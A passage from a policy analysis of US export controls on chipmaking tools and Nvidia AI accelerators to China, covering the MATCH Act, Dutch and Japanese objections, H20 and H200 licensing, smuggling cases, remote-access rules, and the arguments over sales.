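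A licence requirement for servicing would avoid much of this risk, because ASML's engineers would stay in the fabs and the company could keep monitoring its machines. It would also put far less pressure on the fabs than a ban would.

### The Dutch campaign and the money at stake

The Dutch government objects above all to the United States deciding what a Dutch company may sell. In mid-November it formally rejected the bill, citing sovereignty and economic risks, according to IO+'s *Dutch reject US MATCH act over ASML export controls* (2026). It told Politico that the bill's reach over ASML was unacceptable between partners (Stanciuc, *Netherlands calls US bid to curb ASML exports unacceptable*, 2026). A week later the cabinet said the Netherlands would not let others dictate to it (Nieuws.nl, *Kabinet over Match Act*, 2026).

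Parliament then took the unusual step of writing directly to the US Congress, after a large majority voted for a motion against the bill in its current form. In the letter, parliament warned that the law would replace partnership with coercion, Nieuws.nl's *Tweede Kamer vraagt VS exportbeperkingen ASML te stoppen* (2026) reported. Dutch IT Channel's *Minister Sjoerdsma spreekt in Washington over exportrestricties ASML* reported that the trade minister, Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, had already gone to Washington to discuss the bill with Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. He planned another visit for 9 and 10 December, by which time the House's final text already included the bill.

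ASML could lose up to $9 billion in sales, according to IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026), which draws on the Dutch newspaper Het Financieele Dagblad. This looks like an upper limit. Chinese customers provide about a fifth of ASML's revenue, and a fifth of its 2025 equipment revenue, which TechInsights put at $27.5 billion, is $5.5 billion. The $9 billion presumably includes servicing and expected growth. ASML could also sell some of the affected scanners elsewhere and would keep its business with Samsung and SK Hynix in China.

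ChinaTalk writes that allied companies earn up to 25% of their income from servicing tools in China. This cannot be right for ASML, because all its business in China, including new machines, makes up only about 20% of its income.

The Netherlands has looked for support from the EU. Maroš Šefčovič, the EU's trade commissioner, said in early December that allies should agree on export restrictions through consultation rather than impose them on each other. The EU also has a stake, because the strictest Dutch limits on scanners are now EU law.

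Japan may have more to lose than the Netherlands. Tokyo Electron earned a larger share of its 2024 revenue in China than ASML did, and the bill would also affect Nikon and Canon. The clearest sign of the Japanese government's position is that it has never copied the American ban on servicing. China has threatened to retaliate if it does. The Japanese government might find an American law easier to accept than a ban of its own, because the United States would take the blame, but China might retaliate against Japan anyway.

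Beijing denounced the three bills in July as a threat to global supply chains, Chow reported. ChinaTalk suggests that Beijing's response could be milder than usual because Congress would be imposing the controls. If China complained, Trump's negotiators could reply that the decision was not theirs, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has said he finds it useful to refer Chinese officials to Congress. This may help in talks between China and the United States, but it would do little for the Netherlands or Japan. China's controls on rare earths and its treatment of Nexperia have shown that it can hurt companies in allied countries at short notice.

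### The sponsors' reply

The bill's sponsors answer that the allies have had years to agree. Ricketts calls the current rules unfair to American companies, which lose Chinese sales to competitors whose governments permit those sales. The House Select Committee's figures support this complaint, showing that sales to restricted Chinese firms fell for the American toolmakers and rose for ASML and Tokyo Electron.

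Kim stresses that the bill puts diplomacy first. Its supporters include Jacob Feldgoise of CSET and Samuel Hammond of the Foundation for American Innovation. Feldgoise calls it prudent to work with partners before applying American law abroad. Hammond says that either allies match the controls or the United States closes the loopholes itself. McGuire points out that chipmaking equipment is the largest Dutch export to China and the second-largest Japanese one. He cites this to show how large the gap is, but it also explains why the two governments resist.

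The sponsors make a stronger case for banning sales than for banning servicing. New immersion scanners let Chinese fabs expand, and China has no good substitute yet. A country-wide ban would also remove the need to trace every front company. But the sponsors' summary does not address what happens to the scanners already in China once ASML's engineers leave.

### The pipeline dispute of 1982

The United States has tried to apply its law to allied companies before. In 1982, in response to the repression in Poland, the Reagan administration wanted to stop a pipeline that would bring Soviet gas to Western Europe. With little consultation, it ordered American companies and their European subsidiaries to halt work. European governments shared some of its concern about Poland but were outraged that Washington claimed authority over companies on their soil. They ordered those companies to resume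 work, and a few months later the administration withdrew the sanctions.

ChinaTalk treats this episode as a warning but thinks the MATCH Act would meet less resistance. American officials have discussed chipmaking tools with the Netherlands and Japan for years, so the bill is no surprise. European leaders in 1982 considered the pipeline a matter of national security because they saw Soviet gas as a way to depend less on oil from the Middle East and elsewhere, whereas sales to China matter mainly to particular companies. The Netherlands and Japan have also accepted the American rule where it stops toolmakers in other countries from evading their controls.

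Washington also has more power over ASML than it had over the pipeline's builders, because ASML's machines depend on American technology and the company could hardly continue without it. If the Dutch government ordered ASML to honour its service contracts in China, as European governments did with the pipeline companies, ASML would have to break one country's law or the other's. Neither government is likely to want that. But while Reagan could withdraw his order when it failed, a president could not simply cancel an act of Congress.

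A more recent case suggests that the Dutch government would accommodate Washington. When BIS applied American law to some of ASML's older immersion scanners in 2023, the Dutch government took over the licensing eleven months later rather than telling ASML to defy the rule. The MATCH Act would allow a similar arrangement, because the April text lets officials drop the American controls once an ally has adopted its own. The Netherlands could use this provision to regain formal control over ASML's exports, but only by refusing the licences that Washington wanted it to refuse.

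## Sales of Nvidia accelerators to China: what was allowed, 2022 to 2026

Besides the MATCH Act, the House's defence bill contains two acts on finished accelerators, the AI Overwatch Act and the Chip Security Act. They follow four years in which the US government repeatedly changed what Nvidia could sell to China. It restricted Nvidia's best chips in 2022, then restricted slightly modified versions of them in 2023. In 2025 it stopped sales of a much weaker chip, the H20, and then allowed them again. In January 2026 it opened the way for sales of the H200, which is more than six times as fast as the H20. By then Beijing was itself holding back purchases, and by November Nvidia had stopped shipping H200s to China.

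### The two limits of October 2022

On 26 August 2022 the US government told Nvidia by letter that it needed a licence to sell China the A100 and the H100, its best accelerators. BIS followed with a general rule on 7 October, in the same package that restricted chipmaking machines. A chip needed a licence if it reached both of these limits:

1. A processing score of at least 4,800. BIS calculates the score by multiplying a chip's speed, in trillions of operations a second, by the length in bits of the numbers it works on.
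2. Links to other chips, not counting memory, that carry at least 600 gigabytes a second.

The A100 performs 624 trillion operations a second on eight-bit numbers, so its score is 624 × 8 = 4,992, and its links carry exactly 600 gigabytes a second. BIS evidently based both limits on this chip. It aimed the limit on links at large clusters, because the thousands of chips that train a model together must constantly exchange results.

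The controls covered only chips that reached both limits, so Nvidia could avoid them by slowing the links. In late 2022 it released the A800, an A100 with links of 400 gigabytes a second, and in 2023 it released the H800, an H100 with slower links. The H800 calculated as fast as the H100 for AI work, and its score was more than three times the limit, but Nvidia could sell it without a licence. DeepSeek trained its V3 model on 2,048 H800s.

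### The thresholds of October 2023 and the H20

BIS closed this gap on 17 October 2023 by dropping the limit on links. It also introduced performance density, which is the score divided by the area of the die in square millimetres. Without a density limit, a designer could have split one powerful accelerator into several small chips that each stayed under the score. For data-centre chips, the rule had two levels:

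- Exporters needed a licence for a score of 4,800 or more, or for a score of 1,600 or more with a density of at least 5.92.
- They had to notify BIS before shipping chips with a score between 2,400 and 4,800 and a density between 1.6 and 5.92, or with a score of 1,600 or more and a density between 3.2 and 5.92.

Within a week the government told Nvidia to apply the new licence requirement immediately, which ended sales of the A800 and H800. Nvidia then designed the H20. It performs 296 trillion eight-bit operations a second, which gives it a score of 2,368, just under the limit of 2,400. On a die the size of the H100's (814 mm²), its density is 2.9, also below the relevant limit of 3.2. The H20 therefore needed neither a licence nor a notification.

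The H20 has only 15% of the H100's arithmetic speed but about a fifth more memory bandwidth, which BIS had not limited. That makes it poor for training but fairly good for decode, which depends mostly on memory bandwidth.

The table gives Nvidia's ratings for its main data-centre versions, leaving out the higher speeds it advertises for data with many zeros.

| Chip | Eight-bit operations a second (trillions) | BIS score | Memory bandwidth (terabytes a second) | Links (gigabytes a second) | Legal status for China |
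|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 624 | 4,992 | 2.0 | 600 | Licence needed since August 2022 |
| A800 | 624 | 4,992 | 2.0 | 400 | No licence needed until October 2023 |
| H100 | 1,979 | 15,832 | 3.35 | 900 | Licence needed since August 2022 |
| H800 | 1,979 | 15,832 | 3.35 | 400 | No licence needed until October 2023 |
| H20 | 296 | 2,368 | 4.0 | 900 | No licence needed until April 2025 |
| H200 | 1,979 | 15,832 | 4.8 | 900 | Case-by-case licensing since January 2026 |
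| B200 (Blackwell) | about 4,500 | about 36,000 | 8.0 | 1,800 | Licence needed, with a presumption of denial |

### The H20 is stopped and released, 2025

In April 2025 the US government told Nvidia that it needed a licence to sell China the H20 or any other chip that matched its memory bandwidth, interconnect bandwidth or a combination of the two. Officials cited the risk that the chips would end up in a Chinese supercomputer. Nvidia wrote off $4.5 billion, mostly for H20 stock and purchase commitments.

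Three months later the administration reversed the decision and assured Nvidia that it could resume shipments (Becher, *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China*). In August President Trump confirmed an unusual condition that Nvidia would pay the government 15% of its revenue from H20 sales to China, and AMD would pay the same share on its comparable chip, the MI308. Later that month Nvidia told investors that officials expected 15% or more, but that the government had not published a regulation to put the arrangement into law.

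The 15% payment hardly mattered, because Chinese companies bought few chips. At the end of July 2025, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain alleged security risks in the H20, including a possible "backdoor". Nvidia denied that the chip had one. Chinese officials then discouraged companies from buying it. Nvidia sold about $50 million worth of H20s in the quarter that ended in October 2025, 15% of which is $7.5 million.

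### The H200 and its conditions

In December 2025, after his summit with Xi Jinping, Trump said he would let Nvidia sell the H200 to approved Chinese customers. BIS changed its licensing policy in January 2026. It had until then presumed that it would refuse such applications, but it now considers them case by case if the chip's score is below 21,000 and its memory bandwidth is below 6.5 terabytes a second. The H200 meets both limits and the B200 neither. The policy also has several conditions:

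- The exporter must certify that American customers have enough supply and that the Chinese orders will not take foundry capacity away from them.
- Shipments of a product to China may not exceed half of what the exporter has shipped to American customers, measured in computing power.
- An independent laboratory in the United States must test the chips to confirm their performance.
- The buyer must have procedures to prevent unauthorised use, including remote use.

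The US government takes its share through a 25% tariff. TSMC makes the H200 in Taiwan, and Nvidia has to bring the chips into the United States before sending them to China, so it owes the tariff when they arrive. The US Constitution forbids taxes on exports, which is probably why the government chose an import duty. Unlike the previous year's 15% share, this payment has a formal legal basis.

By May the Commerce Department had cleared about ten Chinese companies, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance. Three more companies, including a unit of the telecoms firm ZTE, later received approval to buy Nvidia and AMD chips, according to AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026).

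### Beijing's limits and the count of deliveries

US approval did not lead to deliveries at first. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei braces for $12 billion in AI chip revenue* (2026) reported in May that Nvidia had not shipped any H200s, because the two governments had set conflicting conditions. The United States required Chinese customers to use the chips only inside China, while Beijing had told its technology companies to keep Nvidia hardware for their operations abroad.

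On 14 July Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told the House Foreign Affairs Committee that shipments had begun but that there were "very few". His statement covered both mainland China and Hong Kong (Quaggin, 2026, *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals*).

Beijing then began to issue import licences case by case (James, 2026, *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*). ByteDance and Tencent each received about 10,000 H200s in the summer. The United States had cleared them to buy up to 100,000 each, but Beijing wanted the rest kept outside the mainland to protect demand for Chinese chips. Regulators told the companies they could ship to Hong Kong, according to a Financial Times report summarised in Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia H200 Chips Reach China in Small Shipments* (2026). Storing chips there could satisfy both governments,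 because American export law treats Hong Kong as part of China, while China treats it as a separate customs area.

Colette Kress, Nvidia's finance chief, said in August that H200s for Chinese customers had brought in less than 1% of the previous quarter's data-centre revenue, according to 凤凰网's *H200流入中国 英伟达坦言相关营收占比不足1%* (2026). Data-centre revenue that quarter was $89 billion, so those H200s brought in less than $890 million. In the next quarter, which ended on 25 October, Nvidia sold China $2.4 billion of licensed chips from the Hopper generation, which includes the H200. That was 2.2% of its reported data-centre revenue of $107.6 billion.

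Kress, by then interim chief executive, announced on 17 November that Nvidia was no longer shipping these products to China. She gave no reason and did not say whether the halt was permanent, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). Reuters had reported earlier that month that several large Chinese internet companies had each obtained about 10,000 H200s, and that around 600,000 more were waiting in Hong Kong because Beijing had not approved large-scale imports.

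The 600,000 figure is hard to reconcile with Nvidia's revenue. At an assumed price of $25,000 per chip, $2.4 billion pays for 96,000 H200s, and the previous quarter's sales add at most about 36,000. A stock of 600,000 would be worth $15 billion. Either Nvidia had not yet booked most of those chips as sales, or the number is much too high. The deliveries to the mainland are better supported, since two separate reports give about 10,000 chips per company. If "several" means five companies, about 50,000 chips had arrived.

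An H200 has the same rated arithmetic speed as an H100, so 50,000 of them count as 50,000 H100-equivalents, or about 6% of what Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce in 2026. The 600,000 chips, if they exist, would equal about two-thirds of Huawei's expected output. If ten companies bought 100,000 chips each, the total would exceed that output.

### Purchases through foreign subsidiaries

Blackwell chips have never been among those Chinese companies may buy under the 2026 policy, but some companies may have bought them legally outside China. From October 2023, the licence requirement depended on where the buyer was headquartered, so a Singapore subsidiary of Alibaba needed a licence just as Alibaba did. Whether such subsidiaries still needed one became uncertain in May 2025, when the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the AI Diffusion Rule, which had rewritten the earlier requirements.

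Stanciuc (2026), in *Trump officials fear a loophole let Chinese firms buy Nvidia Blackwells*, traces the loophole to this change. Officials worried that a Chinese company's subsidiary could buy Blackwell servers without a licence in most countries outside China. BIS issued guidance on foreign subsidiaries on 31 May 2026 to close the loophole.

The guidance led to a dispute over chips that Chinese companies already had. At the July hearing, Bill Huizenga, a Republican congressman, asked Kessler why the guidance let them keep Blackwells obtained through smuggling or loopholes. Kessler answered that companies without a licence should report the violation themselves. Huizenga called the answer unacceptable.

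There is no public count of the Blackwells that Chinese subsidiaries bought that year. The US government considered its own rules unclear enough to need a correction. Chinese companies are suspected of having used the gap on a large scale, but this has not been established.

### Computing rented abroad

A Chinese company can also use an accelerator without owning it, by renting time on servers in a country such as Malaysia. It sends its data over the internet and receives the trained model or the answers back. The chip never enters China, so controls on shipments do not apply. In December, Senator Tim Scott referred to reports that Chinese developers were using advanced American chips this way in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*).

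The US government restricted the practice in November 2026. BIS (2026) announced a rule to bring remote access into line with the controls on physical shipments, and noted that the Treasury and the National Security Council had directed and written it. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), it took effect on 19 November and introduced two main licence requirements:

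- For advanced chips used in any data centre that provides "significant" computing power to companies with a headquarters or ultimate parent in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo.
- For advanced chips sent to or resold within Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where BIS sees a risk of diversion. Buyers with an American parent company are exempt if the exporter reports the sale.

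A Malaysian company that wants Blackwell servers to rent to ByteDance now needs a licence under both provisions. A Japanese company with the same customer needs one only because of ByteDance, and if its customers are Japanese carmakers, neither provision requires one. The rule controls the chips rather than the rental contract, so chip sellers and data centres have to know who will use the chips.

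The same rule restored older licence requirements for several other groups of countries. It also gave foundries fewer ways to overcome the presumption in the Foundry Due Diligence Rule, which shows that BIS treats the Foundry Due Diligence Rule as still in force.

### Smuggling

Smugglers typically buy servers through a company in a country where sales are legal, name a false end user and then ship them on to China. In one American case, the Justice Department announced in December 2025 that a Texas businessman, Alan Hao Hsu, and his company had pleaded guilty in connection with a scheme to export at least $160 million of H100s and H200s. At $25,000 per chip, that would be about 6,400 accelerators.

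The total number of smuggled chips is much less certain. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated in 2025 that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips had been smuggled into China in 2024, with a middle estimate of 140,000. If the middle estimate is roughly right, smugglers brought in more accelerators in 2024 than Nvidia is known to have delivered to the mainland under licence in 2026.

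In May 2025 Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said there was no evidence of any diversion of AI chips. He acknowledged smuggling for the first time before the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December 2026, according to NPR's *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026). He said that, "regretfully", he did believe that "computers are being smuggled with our chips in it". *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security* (Mollman, 2026) reported that he maintained Nvidia had complied with export controls and was improving its safeguards.

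Much of the hearing concerned Megaspeed, a Singapore company that bought Nvidia's products. Huang testified that Nvidia had found no proof that Megaspeed or its affiliates had smuggled chips, but was investigating. Megaspeed had blocked some of Nvidia's attempts to inspect shipments, according to The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing* (2026). Senators also questioned Huang about his relationship with Alice Huang, a former Megaspeed executive whom US officials reportedly suspect of ties to Chinese intelligence. He said he did not believe she was a spy and denied giving her sensitive company information.

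Five days later the Justice Department unsealed an indictment of Shuwei Shao, the head of a Chinese electronics company that the department did not name. Prosecutors allege that Shao conspired to divert servers containing Nvidia chips to China (CBS News, *Executive who worked with Megaspeed charged with diverting Nvidia tech to China*) and did so on Megaspeed's behalf (Scripps News, *Chinese CEO working on behalf of Megaspeed diverted Nvidia AI chips*, 2026).

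Megaspeed denies wrongdoing, and the charges against Shao have not yet gone to trial. Huang's admission shows that smuggling happens, as the Texas guilty pleas already had, but not that Megaspeed took part or that anyone at Nvidia knowingly helped.

### The AI Overwatch Act and the Chip Security Act

Members of both parties introduced the two bills, which like the MATCH Act are not yet law, in the House and the Senate.

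The AI Overwatch Act, led in the Senate by the Republican Jim Banks, would ban Nvidia and other companies from selling Blackwell-level chips to China and other countries of concern for at least 18 months, according to The Business Times. BIS already refuses such sales as a matter of policy. The administration can change that policy by itself, as it did for the H200, but it could not lift the act's ban during that period. The ban would apparently leave H200 licensing in place, because the H200's performance score is less than half the B200's.

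Brian Mast, the Republican chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, introduced a version in December 2025 that went further in one respect. It would have required the administration to notify Congress before licensing advanced chips for China and given Congress 30 days to block the sale, much as it can with arms exports.

The Chip Security Act is meant to curb chip smuggling. As introduced in May 2025, it would give the Commerce Department 180 days to require that every export-controlled AI chip, or the product containing it, have a means of verifying its location before it leaves the United States. Exporters would have to tell BIS promptly if they learned that a chip was somewhere other than its declared location, had gone to another user or showed signs of tampering. The department would also have to study further security features and could require them later.

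One way to verify a chip's location is to time its reply to a server in a known place. The server sends the chip a random number, which the chip signs with a secret key and sends back. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 km in a millisecond, so if the exchange takes 10 milliseconds, the chip is at most 1,000 km away. If the server is in Singapore, such a reply would rule out mainland China, which is more than 1,500 km away at its nearest point. A congested network can make a chip seem farther away than it is, but never nearer. The check would detect that a server had moved from Malaysia to China, but not that a Chinese company was renting it in Malaysia.

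## Arguments for and against selling accelerators to China

Supporters of sales argue that Chinese companies with access to Nvidia's chips will buy fewer from Huawei, which would hold back China's own chip industry. Opponents answer that Huawei already sells everything it can make, so every Nvidia chip adds to China's computing power. Companies on both sides have money at stake. Nvidia wants its Chinese market back, while Anthropic, an American AI company that campaigns for tighter controls, competes with the Chinese developers who would use the chips.

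### Keeping developers on Nvidia's software

Most AI developers program Nvidia's chips through CUDA, a software platform that Nvidia has built over two decades. Nearly every AI framework and published model works with it. A developer who moves to Huawei's chips has to adapt their code to CANN, Huawei's newer equivalent, and then find out why parts of the code run slowly or crash.

Supporters of sales want Chinese developers to keep avoiding that work. Nvidia's Jensen Huang and David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, argue that selling China chips that are a generation or two old earns money for Nvidia and the US government and leads Chinese companies to build their AI systems on American software, according to Wang and Delach's *Acceleration or Autonomy*. Huang has called losing this dependence a "horrible outcome" for the United States, according to The Next Web's *US export controls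 are pushing China's AI chip industry away from GPUs*.

Chinese labs do depend on Nvidia, at least for training. DeepSeek went back to Nvidia chips after failing to train its R2 model on Huawei's Ascends, and Epoch AI notes that Chinese labs still choose Nvidia when they can. Chinese official media share Huang's view of CUDA. In July 2025 the People's Daily, the Communist Party's newspaper, published an interview warning that Nvidia uses CUDA to lock in customers and urging China to build its own tools for developers.

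Nvidia's hold is weaker for running finished models. The Next Web reports that DeepSeek has spent months rewriting its core code for Huawei's CANN software. According to Geopolitical Monitor, DeepSeek has also published what other companies need to immediately run its models on Huawei's chips. Brookings' *If superintelligence isn't imminent* mentions a recent model that the Chinese company Zhipu built with Huawei's Ascend chips.

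Shutting Nvidia out could speed up this shift. Nvidia improved its software partly because leading AI companies pushed its chips to their limits and exposed the faults. Chinese developers with no alternative could do the same for Huawei, and Epoch AI thinks they may share more about their models with Huawei than Western companies share with Nvidia. Epoch AI thinks this process is at an early stage, with CANN still years behind CUDA.

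Nvidia's argument holds only if the chips it sells in China are good enough to keep developers using CUDA. Morgan Stanley figures cited by The Next Web show Huawei's Ascend 950 and Cambricon's Siyuan 690 producing 50 to 150% more tokens a second than Nvidia's H20, so developers have little reason to stay with CUDA for the H20. The H200 would give them more reason to stay, but it would also add far more to China's computing power than the H20 does.

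Even if the plan worked, CUDA is only part of what American companies sell. Feith (2026), a former National Security Council official, argued in *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on Banking, Housing, and Urban Affairs* that chip sales could help Chinese companies train better models and build cloud services that compete with American ones in other countries. Feith therefore thinks Nvidia's share of the Chinese market is the wrong measure of success.

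### Taking customers from Huawei

ITIF's *Trump Administration Gets H200 Chip Sales to China Right and Wrong* (2025) makes the commercial case against a ban. It argues that the American ban gave Beijing what it wanted, because Beijing would rather have Chinese companies buy domestic chips, even inferior ones. A commentary in Fortune (2025) adds that the controls made chips a matter of national pride and set off a surge in Chinese investment, so American companies may never win the market back.

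On this view, Huawei needs its customers' money to pay for new designs and their complaints to improve its products, and Nvidia's sales in China could deprive it of both. Huawei expects about $12 billion in AI chip revenue in 2026, while a million H200s at an assumed $25,000 each would cost Chinese buyers $25 billion. If those buyers had fixed budgets and Huawei had chips to spare, Huawei would lose much of its business to Nvidia.

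In 2026 Huawei had no chips to spare. The effect of sales on China's computing power is:

change in China's total = H200s sold − domestic production lost

with both quantities in H100-equivalents. A million H200s would add about a million H100-equivalents, compared with the 880,000 that Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce in 2026. Even if the sales stopped all Ascend production, China would end up 120,000 ahead. Each H200 would have to displace 1.7 average Ascends just to leave China's total unchanged.

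Huawei's actual loss would probably be close to zero, because memory supply limits its production and its orders exceed its output. Suppose customers want 200,000 Ascends and Huawei can make 150,000. If ByteDance gets 30,000 H200s and cancels 30,000 Ascends, Huawei sells those Ascends to customers who would otherwise have waited, and it loses no revenue. Its production would fall only if customers cancelled more than 50,000 orders, the number it could not fill.

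The Ascend 950PR might be an exception. It uses slower memory that China already makes in large quantities, so weaker demand could in principle reduce its production. But it accounts for only about 380,000 H100-equivalents. If sales of a million H200s eliminated all of that production, China would still gain a net 620,000.

Lower estimates of Huawei's output make the gain look even larger. Feith cites the Institute for Progress, a think tank that expects Huawei to make the equivalent of 62,000 to 160,000 Nvidia B300s in 2026. That is about 210,000 to 550,000 H100-equivalents by Epoch AI's rating of the B300.

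### Could sales hold Huawei back over several years?

Sales could hurt Huawei more once it has enough memory, because each customer it loses could then reduce its production. Suppose the United States sells a million H200s a year from 2026 to 2028, and the entire effect on Huawei comes in 2030. The table shows how much of Huawei's 2030 output the sales would have to prevent for China to end up acquiring less computing power overall.

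| Huawei's 2030 output without sales (H100-equivalents) | Share that sales must prevent |
|---|---|
| 3 million | 100% |
| 6 million | 50% |
| 12 million | 25% |
| 18 million | 17% |

The two highest output figures come from an Epoch AI scenario that is very favourable to China, so the displacement argument is most convincing to someone who expects Huawei to overcome its shortages. If controls on tools and memory keep Huawei's output at a few million, Huawei could not realistically lose enough customers to offset three million H200s. China would also have used those H200s for two to four years before Huawei's production fell.

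Lost revenue seems unlikely to cause such a fall, because the Chinese government can replace it. Beijing set aside nearly $70 billion for the chip industry in December 2025, on top of an estimated $145 billion already spent, according to congressional testimony published by FDD (2026), a Washington think tank. Huawei's memory supplier CXMT earns its high profits from ordinary memory, which H200 sales would not affect.

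Software experience is harder to replace with subsidies. If better software let developers use 40% of an Ascend's rated speed instead of 30%, every Ascend would do a third more work, including those already installed. With Ascends equivalent to 12 million H100s, that would be like adding 4 million more H100s. These percentages are illustrative, but at that scale, delaying CANN's improvement could eventually deprive China of more computing power than three million H200s would provide.

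But Beijing can limit this damage by controlling what companies import and how they use it. In July 2026 officials told Alibaba, ByteDance and DeepSeek that they could get permission to buy limited numbers of H200s for training, according to a report by The Information summarised in AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026). The officials wanted companies to give Chinese chips priority for running models, and might approve fewer than 200,000 H200s in total. Wang and Delach write that Beijing also considered tying each H200 order to a quota of domestic chips.

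Under such rules, China imports Nvidia chips for the work Huawei's chips do worst and reserves most of the remaining demand for Huawei. These sales would add to China's computing power and displace few Huawei chips. They would still slow the development of Huawei's CANN software for training, because the developers best able to test it would be using Nvidia chips.

### Money for American research

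Huang argues that exports bring the United States revenue, taxes and jobs, and spread American technology around the world, as Fox Business' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang warns China has 'all the chips they need'* reports. Nvidia could spend some of the revenue designing better chips. According to McGuire, China provided 20 to 25% of Nvidia's revenue before the controls.

The money from Chinese sales matters less now because Nvidia has grown so much. At its late-2026 rate of sales, another $25 billion a year from China would raise data-centre revenue by about 6%. The US government could collect up to about $6 billion through its 25% tariff, but Nvidia is unlikely to need Chinese sales to pay for its research.

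Sales to China might also leave American customers with fewer chips. An H200 has 141 gigabytes of HBM and a B300 has 288, so the memory in a million H200s could equip about 490,000 B300s. Those would provide as much computing power as about 1.7 million H100s. If memory is the only constraint, American buyers lose more computing power than China gains.

CSIS's *Export Controls* argues that H200 exports take little supply from Nvidia's newest American products, and therefore opposes further restrictions. This is convincing for logic dies, because TSMC makes the H200 on an older process than Nvidia's Rubin chips, but less so for memory, which is scarce throughout the industry. An exporter can certify that American customers have enough supply, as the 2026 licensing policy requires, and still use memory that could have gone into a faster chip.

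### Preserving leverage over China

If Chinese companies depend on Nvidia, the United States can threaten to cut them off. It can no longer make that threat once it has banned all sales. This is a reasonable argument for selling chips that China cannot replace, especially if the United States also stops China from building its own.

Washington has already weakened its threat to cut off chip sales by carrying it out in 2025, when it temporarily stopped sales of the H20, a chip around which Chinese companies had built their systems. According to Wang and Delach, the Chinese newspaper Economic Daily argued in December 2025 that a temporary loosening could not restore trust. Geopolitical Monitor argues that the H200 licensing policy allowed Chinese companies to buy chips without making future access predictable, so they cannot rely on American chips for long-term plans.

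Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) says Washington's changing positions have produced "the worst of both worlds". It argues that chips are not a permanent chokepoint, partly because smuggling is widespread.

Chips are also a weaker means of pressure than chipmaking machines. A scanner needs parts and servicing from its maker, but an H200 in a Chinese data centre will keep working without further deliveries. Stopping sales would only slow a company's expansion and make failed chips harder to replace.

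### Computing power China cannot make itself

McGuire calculated in December 2025 that three million H200s would give China more computing power in 2026 than its own chipmakers could produce in a year until 2028 or 2029 at the earliest. Epoch AI later forecast that Huawei could make just under a million H100-equivalents with Chinese HBM in 2028, which supports McGuire's calculation.

McGuire's calculation assumed three million accelerators, equal to about 9% of the computing power he expected Nvidia to produce. Actual deliveries to mainland China were far smaller, perhaps 50,000 by November 2026, so his calculation is best read as a warning about unrestricted sales.

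Such sales could greatly increase the computing power of individual Chinese companies. If Alibaba, Tencent, Baidu and ByteDance shared three million H200s equally, each would have 750,000 chips, with nearly three times the computing power of xAI's Colossus data centre in Memphis, the world's largest when McGuire wrote. The companies could also build data centres abroad. McGuire had found no evidence that any Chinese company owned and operated a large AI cluster outside China.

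The H200 also contains HBM that American rules bar from sale to China as a separate product. A million H200s contain 141 million gigabytes of HBM, about six times as much as in the 240,000 Ascend 950DTs that Epoch AI expected Huawei to make with Chinese HBM in 2026. Selling the H200 therefore undoes much of the effect of the HBM control.

ITIF replies that the H200 is not Nvidia's best chip, since its design dates from 2022 and two generations have followed. Semafor's *With chip exports, the US-China AI race will go global* also predicted that China would remain behind in the largest training clusters even with H200s, though it could use them to sell AI services. Both points compare China with the United States, but the H200 would be a large improvement on what China could otherwise buy. It is about 30% more powerful on paper than Huawei's Ascend 910C, according to Carnegie Endowment (2025),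 and the gap is wider in actual use.

### Military use

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said selling advanced chips to China was "a bit like selling nuclear weapons to North Korea" (Bloomberg, *Anthropic CEO Says Selling Advanced AI Chips to China Is 'Crazy'*, 2026). Nvidia's spokesman told Semafor that its chips are "not weapons, arms, or atomic bombs". Nvidia argues that American security is stronger when approved commercial buyers choose American products.

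The comparison with nuclear weapons is poor, since most buyers would use the chips for ordinary business. But commercial hardware can reach military researchers. Feith cites a Reuters report that two Chinese universities close to the armed forces bought servers from the American company Super Micro, even though both universities were already on the Entity List.

Refusing to sell H200s is unlikely to keep accelerators from the Chinese military altogether. Many military tasks probably need only a few thousand chips, which the government could take from Huawei's output or get from smugglers. The armed forces may even prefer Huawei's chips, because Chinese state media have warned that foreign chips in critical systems could allow surveillance or a remote shutdown.

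A more serious concern is that the Chinese military could use commercial developers' best models. Feith points to AI's growing ability to find targets, follow individuals and carry out cyberattacks. If more computing power leads to better commercial models, H200s in an Alibaba data centre could help the armed forces even if the military never acquires the chips. The military argument therefore depends largely on how much Chinese models improve with more computing power.

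### Would China build its own chips anyway?

Feith argues that controls do not create China's desire for self-sufficiency. China came to lead or dominate in high-speed rail, solar panels, batteries and drones, none of which faced comparable American export controls. Its Made in China 2025 plan set targets for chips in 2015, seven years before the first broad controls on accelerators. He concludes that looser controls would only subsidise China's push for self-sufficiency.

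Perry World House's *U.S. Semiconductors and China's AI Military Ambitions* describes Beijing's strategy as a "portfolio approach", in which the government pays for domestic chips while companies buy foreign ones for as long as they can. Because Beijing thinks Washington could stop sales at any time, a pause in the restrictions gives it no reason to cut its subsidies.

The opposing view is that the controls greatly strengthened an ambition China already had. The Cipher Brief's *Export Controls Backfire* reports that Huawei's founder, Ren Zhengfei, told Xi Jinping in February 2025 that recent breakthroughs had eased his worries about advanced chip production. But an expert it interviewed thinks the controls still work, even with the current level of smuggling, because they make China's AI development much more expensive.

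Both accounts can be right, because Beijing had long wanted a domestic chip industry, while Chinese AI companies preferred Nvidia's better products. American restrictions gave the companies their own reason to help Huawei, which probably sped up the switch to domestic chips.

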